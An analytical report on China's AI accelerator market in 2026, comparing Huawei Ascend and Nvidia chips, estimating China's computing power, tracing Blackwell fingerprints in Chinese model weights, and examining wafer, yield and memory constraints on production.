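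The same method suggests that losing the H20 hurt Chinese buyers more than a comparison of arithmetic speed alone implies. IDC's count of Nvidia chips fell by about 532,000 in a year. If all of these were H20s, they had the arithmetic speed of only 80,000 H100s, which Huawei's growth alone could have replaced. But they had the memory speed of 635,000 H100s. Nvidia's competitors shipped 640,000 more chips than a year earlier. Even if all of those had memory as fast as the 910C's, they would have added the memory speed of only about 610,000 H100s. The chips sold in China in early 2026 therefore probably had more total arithmetic speed than those sold a year earlier, but less total memory speed.

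Chipmakers usually compare their chips on the most flattering measure. Huawei promotes the Atlas 350 as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Its 8-bit speed is about 2.7 times the H20's, but its memory is only about a third as fast. Its advantage in generating images and other media is at most 60%, according to the report that TrendForce cites.

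Software can matter as much as hardware. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, one program for running models produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228, on the same Nvidia system and at a similar speed for each user. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and expects Huawei's Ascend chips to fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's chips do.

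Independent tests of Ascend chips are scarce. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, below the 79% its peak speed implies. At 60%, if every Ascend chip shipped in the first half were a 910C, together they would equal about 340,000 H100s rather than 450,000. ChinaTalk considers the real quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question until outside testers can measure them.

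Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The first figure comes from Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, which includes memory and communication between chips and so captures improvements that arithmetic speed alone misses.

### How Huawei joins weaker chips into one system

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Nvidia's closest product, the NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a single rack.

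| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| H100-equivalents | about 300 | about 165 to 180 |
| Link speed per chip, GB per second each way | 400 | 900 |
| Links between chips | copper within racks, optical between them | copper |

The CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the rated computing power of the NVL72, with more than five times as many chips. In both systems, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. A chip in an NVL72 that needs data from another rack has to use a network a ninth as fast, so a job that needs 100 chips may run more smoothly on Huawei's system.

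Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 950DT chips, with 64 chips in each cabinet, 16 cabinets in each group and eight groups in total. Data moving between distant chips has to cross shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which would show how well the system handles a job spread over thousands of chips.

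The design should suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized parts and use only a few for each token. Spreading these parts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow Nvidia's advantage in practice, but there are too few results from real workloads to say by how much.

The Atlas 950 on Huawei's product page is also weaker than the one Huawei announced in September 2025. Huawei promised 8 EFLOPS at 8 bits and 1,152 terabytes of memory. The listed version's cabinet specifications add up to 7.5 EFLOPS and, with 96 gigabytes per chip, about 786 terabytes of memory, roughly a third less than announced.

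Huawei's strategy fits IDC's view, reported by 劉, that competition is shifting from single chips to whole systems. Huawei said it had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix-type systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If the additional 700 were full size, they contained about 269,000 chips, perhaps a quarter of the Ascends Huawei shipped in that time.

This strategy also affects market share measured in units. Matching one NVL72 takes about 210 of Huawei's 910Cs, so a buyer switching from B300s needs almost three 910Cs for each B300. A buyer replacing H20s needs only one 910C for every five H20s, if the workload is limited by arithmetic speed.

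### What the extra chips cost in power

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, one CloudMatrix 384 would need about 640 kilowatts.

The world's AI chips provided about 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a third of the figure for Horinger. The comparison is rough because the two power totals may cover different equipment, and because Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power partly from assumptions about how efficient the chips are.

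The new generation may not use less power per H100-equivalent at 8 bits. An Atlas 950 cabinet has a 100-kilowatt power supply for about 30 H100-equivalents, or up to 3.4 kilowatts each. Its actual consumption should be lower, since a power supply needs some spare capacity. A full system has 128 of these cabinets, which together could draw up to 12.8 megawatts, not counting its 32 communications cabinets.

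The CloudMatrix 384 also costs more per H100-equivalent. Its reported price is $8.2 million, or about $27,000 per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI, HSBC estimated that an NVL72 with B300s costs $3 million, or $17,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. But for Chinese companies that can't legally buy B300s, smuggled or rented chips are a more relevant comparison.

### Estimates of China's total computing power

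ChinaTalk made the most detailed public estimate of computing power broken down by chipmaker. It multiplied the number of chips from each company by their 8-bit speed. It used company filings and Epoch AI's data to count legal sales and Chinese production, and a simulation to estimate smuggling. The table shows its median estimates for chips inside China, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share* |
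|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 701,000 | 39% |
| Nvidia, smuggled | about 378,000 | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia, legal | 1.93 million | 441,000 | 24% |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 71,000 | 4% |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 2% |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 | 1% |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 | 1% |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 | 1% |
| Five smaller Chinese companies | 195,000 | 37,000 | 2% |
| Total | about 4.8 million | 1.82 million | 100% |

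Nvidia's legal and smuggled chips together provided 49% of the total computing power, ten percentage points more than Huawei's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, which raises the total to 2.8 million. The 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and smuggling and rentals are the least certain parts of the estimate.

The estimate doesn't include gaming cards. A million of them at 0.30 H100-equivalents each would add 300,000, about a sixth of the total inside China, and raise Nvidia's share to 56%.

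A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end. However, the companion article describes its method as less precise and more reliant on guesswork, so the close match is partly luck.

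Chinese official figures are somewhat lower, but they may cover different equipment. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference that put the country's AI computing power at 788 EFLOPS at 16 bits in June 2025. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million inside China.

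Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what researchers include. Epoch AI put the share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips that Chinese customers had bought legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. In October 2026 it used customs records and estimates of Chinese production instead, and found that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China.

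## Which chips Chinese developers use to train and run models

Chinese developers still train most of their leading models on Nvidia chips, but they increasingly run the finished models on Chinese ones (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, DIGITIMES, July 2026). Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su said in November that Chinese companies were still training on Nvidia's most advanced chips (*China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, China Money Network, 2026).

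### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

The most direct evidence of which chips trained Chinese models comes from the models' weights, which many Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, analyzed these weights in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It found that six models released since April by four Chinese companies had weights that matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

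The method relies on the random numbers that a model's weights start with. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, calculates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same numbers. A GPU assigns the weights in turn to many threads, which run in parallel. With 100 threads, the first fills in weights 1, 101 and 201, but with 120 threads it fills in weights 1, 121 and 241, so most of the numbers end up in different places.

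PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the GPU's processing units, so the layout of the starting numbers depends on the type of chip.

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwells paired with an Nvidia CPU) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes almost all the weights but leaves traces of their initial values. Weights for words that never occur in the training data barely change, and many others keep a faint statistical link to their initial values. The researchers searched for the seed and thread count that best matched these traces, then tested the result on weights they had left out of the search (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*). They then reproduced two of the matches, those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on real Blackwell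 hardware.

These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above average. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above average.

The study doesn't give an error rate, but its method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. With only 24 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. It could be higher for companies that keep their hardware secret, if their setups are more unusual.

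| Developer | Model and release date | Chips that match the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | Hopper (DeepSeek disclosed H800s) |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, July 2025; K2.5, January 2026 | Hopper (Moonshot disclosed H800s) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July 2026; K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
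| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | newest models the method could read | Hopper |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | no Nvidia trace |

A Hopper match can't distinguish an H800, which Nvidia once sold legally in China, from a restricted H100.

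The matches are evidence of which chips created the starting weights, but a company could then train the model on different chips. Most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code builds on weights from Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. AMD's MI300X can also produce the Blackwell layouts if an operator switches off some of its processing units. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. Nvidia's version matched 363 and AMD's matched none. The researchers consider AMD very unlikely for the other five models but have not excluded it.

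DeepSeek has partly confirmed the result for V4. In September it said that most of the operations used to train the V4 models were written in TileLang, a programming language it had already shown to work on Nvidia's platform, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026). It did not say which generation of Nvidia chips it used. For Moonshot, the study fits a statement by the White House adviser Michael Kratsios that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The weights do not show where the chips were, and Chinese companies could rent them abroad or get them through smugglers.

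### Why market share says little about training

Training a leading model takes surprisingly few chips. Unemployment Labs estimated the number from each model's size and training data, assuming the chips ran at 35% of peak speed for about two to three months.

| Blackwell chips needed for | At least | Most likely | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
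| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The ranges are wide, but the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, less than 0.5% of the 2 million accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026. If the chips were abroad, IDC didn't count them at all. Nvidia could therefore lose almost the whole Chinese market by units and still supply the chips for most of the country's best models. (The estimates cover only the final training runs. Companies also need chips for experiments and failed attempts.)

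### Models trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". That description fits Huawei's Ascend systems, but Meituan doesn't name the manufacturer. LongCat-2.0 shows no trace of Nvidia chips, which supports Meituan's statement but doesn't prove it, because a developer can create the starting weights on an ordinary CPU and then train on Nvidia chips. The method can identify particular Nvidia chips but not Ascend chips.

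Huawei has published more detail about its own Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra* and *Pangu Ultra MoE* both describe training on thousands of Ascends, and they give the efficiency as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

For example, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 600 billion operations per token. If 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion operations a second, process 200,000 tokens a second, their MFU is 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training and investigating if it is below 30%.

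| Paper | Ascend chips | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* (2025) | 8,192 | Training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token | about 43% MFU as a baseline |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) | about 6,000 | Training a mixture-of-experts model | 30.0% MFU |
| *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) | 128 (910C) | Further training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | stable for all 800 steps |
| *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) | 8 (910B) | Teaching a 7-billion-weight Pangu model to reason more briefly | accuracy about the same as before |

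Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because chips must constantly send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. Most leading Chinese models use this design, so 30% is the more relevant figure. It is not far below the 35% that Unemployment Labs assumed for Nvidia chips.

Large clusters also waste time when developers split a model into stages and pass data through them like an assembly line. Chips in the later stages sit idle until the first data arrives, and chips in the early stages sit idle once they finish. In a simple version with *p* stages and *m* small batches of data, the idle share is (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1). With 8 stages and 32 batches, chips are idle 18% of the time. If a bigger cluster leaves only 8 batches for each copy of the model, the idle share rises to 47%. The Pangu Ultra team reached 43% by balancing the work between stages.

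Roughly 7,000 to 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, about as many chips as in the Pangu clusters, should be enough to train a model like Kimi K3 in place of 2,000 to 3,000 Nvidia Blackwells. This estimate assumes that training uses 30% of the Ascends' peak speed and 35% of the Blackwells', and that a B300 is about 2.9 times as fast as a 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. Matching Blackwells running in 8-bit arithmetic would take twice as many Ascends, since the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends in six months, so the number of chips alone doesn't explain why the leading companies preferred Nvidia.

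The *SLAI T-Rex* run is a much smaller test. Its 800 steps used at most 128 × 8,192 tokens each, or 840 million in total. Training a large model from scratch might take 10 trillion, more than 10,000 times as many. But the paper gives the number of chips, the software and the settings, so another group with 128 of the chips could repeat the run.

Outsiders can't check the Pangu efficiency figures in the same way without a cluster of thousands of Ascends or Huawei's records. MFU can also be wrong if operations are miscounted. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, recalculated the operations per token for its two Ascend programs instead of trusting the programs' own figures. In its smallest model, with 130 million weights, attention, which compares tokens with each other, made up 26.5% of all operations. Leaving it out would turn a true MFU of 40% into 29%, and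 counting operations that never happened would inflate the MFU.

Developers also have reasons to disclose some hardware and hide the rest. Huawei sells Ascend chips, so saying that it trained a successful Pangu model on them helps advertise them. A company that trained on restricted Blackwell chips could expose its suppliers by saying so.

### Running models on Chinese chips

Inference is easier to move to a new chip than training. A company can switch a few servers first and keep the rest on Nvidia. If one server fails, only the users it was serving are interrupted, whereas a failure in a large training run can stop thousands of chips at once.

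Huawei and Cambricon had adapted their chips to DeepSeek V4 by April 24, 2026, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026). The same model could therefore be trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and run for users on Chinese chips. But such an announcement shows only that the model runs on a chip, not that any customer uses it there.

DeepSeek provided better evidence in December, when it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips for its own service (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The company said its own operations had confirmed that Ascends could deliver inference to the highest standards (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). Anyone with suitable Ascends can run the code and measure its speed, but only DeepSeek knows what share of its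 users' requests goes to Ascends rather than Nvidia chips.

Tencent said in June that it planned to bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of 2026. 东方财富网 reported that the chips are for outside customers as well as Tencent's own needs, but Tencent's executives did not give a quantity or name a supplier. Tencent has also ordered Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, which can do the same work.

Much of Huawei's growth in IDC's figures probably came from demand for inference. Huawei chairman Eric Xu said in September that customers mainly use the Ascend 950PR for inference, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). If Huawei's first-half shipments matched Epoch AI's forecast mix, that chip made up almost two-thirds of them.

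### What CUDA provides and what developers must rewrite

CUDA includes a language for programming Nvidia GPUs, a compiler that turns programs into chip instructions, and libraries of fast, tested code for common operations. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, which runs each operation on the chip using small programs called kernels.

Moving an ordinary model to Ascend can therefore require few changes to the model's own code. The software layers underneath have to change, and some need extra software that its makers must update as PyTorch and other tools change.

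| Job | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the chip | CUDA | CANN, Huawei's toolkit |
| Connecting PyTorch to the chip | built into PyTorch | torch-npu |
| Serving a model with vLLM, a popular inference program | built into vLLM | vllm-ascend plugin |
| Writing custom kernels | CUDA or TileLang | Ascend C or TileLang |

The hard part is the custom kernels, which leading companies write to get more speed from the hardware. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports a test in which a 950PR read memory in parallel blocks. The time rose from 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks to 391 with 64, probably because the chip has 56 cores of the relevant type and the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A programmer who had tuned the code for an Nvidia chip would have to divide the work differently.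 Huawei also makes the 950PR with varying numbers of cores and amounts of memory, which can mean more tuning.

Newer compilers do some of this work automatically. In TileLang, a developer describes how to process blocks of data, and the compiler produces the detailed instructions for a particular chip. The Ascend version generates code for Huawei's lower-level Ascend C. On September 30 DeepSeek released it together with Ascend versions of five of its code libraries:

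- DeepGEMM multiplies large matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between many chips.
- FlashMLA handles attention over long texts by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens.
- TileKernels covers routine calculations and memory operations.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that the next step needs.

DeepSeek had already released an Nvidia version of each, so developers who built on those versions can switch to the Ascend ones instead of writing their own. DeepSeek said that every TileLang operation it uses in training now had a fast Ascend version, and that several components came close to the hardware's limits in its tests. The code is public, so others can repeat those tests. Although the release provides the parts needed to train a model on Ascends, it isn't evidence that DeepSeek has trained one.

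### Is the software barrier dissolving?

Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, says the main obstacle for Ascend used to be software rather than the chip. He told reporters that the barrier was still huge two years ago, but that new compiler languages have been lowering it and leading AI labs care less about CUDA than they did. In an interview published in August, he said engineers can revise software within hours, while a new chip takes up to 18 months to produce.

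Liao helped create Ascend, so he has an interest in this view, but some outsiders broadly agree. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI, by contrast, considers Huawei's software far less mature than CUDA.

Developers have had more difficulty than Liao's account suggests. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. Chu describes years in which teams using Chinese chips had to spend a long time adapting software designed around CUDA and saw slow returns. Even the 2026 components required close cooperation between DeepSeek and Huawei, which few smaller companies could expect. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) presents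 the partnership as part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to find alternatives to Nvidia.

Both accounts can be right, because most of the reported difficulties came before the new tools. Switching to Ascends has eased most for inference, and DeepSeek now runs a service on them. Leading companies still chose Blackwells to train models they released as late as autumn 2026. Tighter US restrictions could slow DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). The restrictions would be a much smaller problem if these companies could easily switch to Ascends.

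Huawei designed the Ascend 950DT for training. In September customers were still testing systems built from it, and Xu called the results "pretty good". He expected large-scale supply around the end of the year and a lot of model training on the chip in 2027. Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, about 31 times the size of the 8,192-chip Pangu Ultra cluster, whose efficiency is a poor guide to how well the larger one will work. Xu thought the use of Ascends for training would depend more on how many chips Huawei could get made than on persuading developers.

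## How many chips China can make, and the forecasts

Memory probably limits Huawei's output in 2026 more than silicon wafers do. About a third of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Forecasts of the Chinese share of the 2026 market range from 45% to nearly 90%, largely because the forecasters measure different things.

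### From wafer to finished chip

A factory makes many copies of a processor on one silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and tests them. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging company then joins the working dies to memory, and some of the packages fail too.

Finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

That is the most the silicon allows. If there is memory for fewer chips, memory sets the total.

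In 2025, 莊 reported Morgan Stanley estimates on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 that supply most of the formula's inputs. The bank expected SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to process about 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips that year, with a yield of 30%. A wafer holds 78 Ascend 910B dies, and each 910C needs two. A year's wafers would give about 2 million working dies, or 980,000 pairs. Epoch AI assumes an 80% packaging yield, which would leave 790,000 finished 910Cs. Packaging them would use 7.9 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SMIC doesn't make.

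### Wafers

AI accelerators need an advanced manufacturing process. China's best is in the 7-nanometer class, a name for a generation of technology rather than a measurement. US controls keep the newest circuit-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and can add defects, so the controls reduce both the number of wafers SMIC can make and the share of chips that work. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometer equivalent before 2030.

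Controls on other tools have let more equipment through. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that three Chinese plants had legally bought etching, deposition and inspection equipment that SMIC needed. The US had restricted these tools by user and purpose rather than for the whole country, and two of the buyers had said they would make only older types of chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC have also replaced some imports, according to Morgan Stanley research cited in Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025).

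Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by a factor of three. The table adds figures from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and from the newspaper Nikkei, as reported in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's figures are presumably monthly, like the others.

| Wafers per month | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
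|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year-end | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2025 | 7 nm and below | 22,000 | 42,000 | – |
| Nikkei's sources, February 2026 | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | – | fewer than 20,000 in February | target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| Morgan Stanley, in 莊 | SMIC, AI chips only | 7,000 | – | up to 18,000 |

Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, so both could be right if SMIC had installed many machines that were not yet producing much. A reasonable estimate is about 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 and 40,000 to 60,000 at the end. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add several thousand a month by then, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

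Many companies want these wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's view that memory is Huawei's main problem, because Huawei may get the wafers it needs while smaller companies wait.

SMIC's results are weak evidence of how many accelerators it makes, because it also makes many older kinds of chips. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). When its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, explained record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, the AI-related products he mentioned included specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic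 chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

### Yield

If defects fall at random across a wafer, the yield is *e* to the power of −*AD*, where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70% yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The table applies that rate to Huawei's AI chips. The number of Ascend 950 dies per wafer is an estimate based on the die's area.

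| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 78 | about 140 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 49 |
| Pairs per wafer | 7 | about 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 5.5 | about 12.5 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's round figure of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 950. On these assumptions, a wafer of 950s provides more than twice the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C.

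Nobody outside the industry knows SMIC's yield. CSIS put it at about 20% for fully working 7-nanometer chips, and Morgan Stanley put it at 30% for AI chips in 2025. Both figures could be right, because a company can switch off a die's faulty cores and sell it as a slower version. Huawei sells the 950PR with different numbers of cores.

Huawei's 950 chips would not use up SMIC's advanced capacity, even at a 20% yield. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of them in 2026. Those would take about 8,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield and 4,500 at 35%, less than half of the lowest capacity estimate. SMIC needs the rest for Huawei's phone chips and for accelerators from Huawei's rivals.

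### Packaging

To package a 910C, a company must connect two processor dies and eight stacks of memory on one base. A single bad connection can ruin all ten parts, so failures are expensive. Still, packaging is probably the easiest step for China. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done this kind of work for decades, and Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies.

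Packaging will get harder. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both lower the yield.

### High-bandwidth memory

US controls have restricted sales of finished HBM to China since the end of 2024. They also cover some of the tools for making it. An HBM maker has to etch thousands of tiny holes through each memory die and fill them with metal to connect the layers. The controls cover the tools for filling the holes and some of the tools for etching them.

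Each added layer also lowers the share of stacks that work. If each layer bonds correctly 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 69% of twelve-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

Chinese companies bought heavily before the controls took effect. Wccftech's *China's AI Accelerator Industry Is Nothing Without Access to Foreign HBM* reports that Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million stacks to China. Epoch AI puts the total stockpile at 13 million and works out what was left for Huawei at the start of 2026:

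1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At an 80% packaging yield, these used 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out during 2026. Huawei also built up a stock of processor dies. Epoch AI says it obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers in 2024 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through an intermediary that got around the US controls. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 therefore draws on several kinds of memory:

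| Source of memory | Ascends it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 950PRs |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | 280,000 910Cs |
| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 150,000 910Cs |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 950DTs |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The figures in the smuggling rows are the least reliable. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

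The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It also allows five months for a wafer to end up in a finished chip. The resulting estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what it would be if CXMT made 30,000 wafers a month all year and there were no delay.

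Reports from the industry disagree about whether CXMT can manage even that:

- Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) says CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers to HBM3, the generation that chips like the 950DT need, and aims for mass production by the end of 2026.
- Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also reports a plan for mass production in 2026, with Chinese companies developing the assembly tools.
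- TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT's HBM in January as still in early verification, with mass production delayed by technical problems and pressure to use Chinese suppliers.
- Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites Korean industry insiders who thought mass production in 2026 unlikely.

Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends in the first half of 2026, so it would need about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year. (This assumes that production and shipments in China are the same, which may not be quite true.) The 950PR and 910C would supply about 610,000, little more than in the first half. Nearly all the growth would have to come from the 950DT, which needs Chinese or smuggled HBM. In September Huawei expected large-scale supply of 950DT systems only around the end of the year, so a total of about 1.2 million looks at least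 as likely as 1.5 million.

### IDC's forecast for the rest of 2026

IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to rise 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall 9%, according to 劉. From a base of 4 million, 19% growth would bring accelerator shipments to 4.76 million for the year. Since 2.01 million shipped in the first half, the second half would have to reach 2.75 million, 37% more.

Even if GPU shipments fall in 2026 as IDC forecasts, they would rise in the second half of the year. Nvidia, AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX together shipped about 2.56 million GPUs in 2025. A 9% fall would leave 2.33 million, of which 991,000 shipped in the first half, so IDC's forecast implies at least 1.34 million in the second. That would be 35% more than in the first half and probably more than in the second half of 2025.

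IDC's forecast for GPUs is probably too high, and its forecast for the whole market may be too, unless gaming cards or smuggled chips make up for the limited supply. Nvidia sold at most about 120,000 H200s and other Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. It then stopped shipping them, after IDC had made its forecast. Its new RTX PRO 5500 won't ship commercially until 2027. Chinese GPU makers are growing quickly, but they and AMD together shipped only about 310,000 units in the first half.

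### Forecasts of the Chinese share

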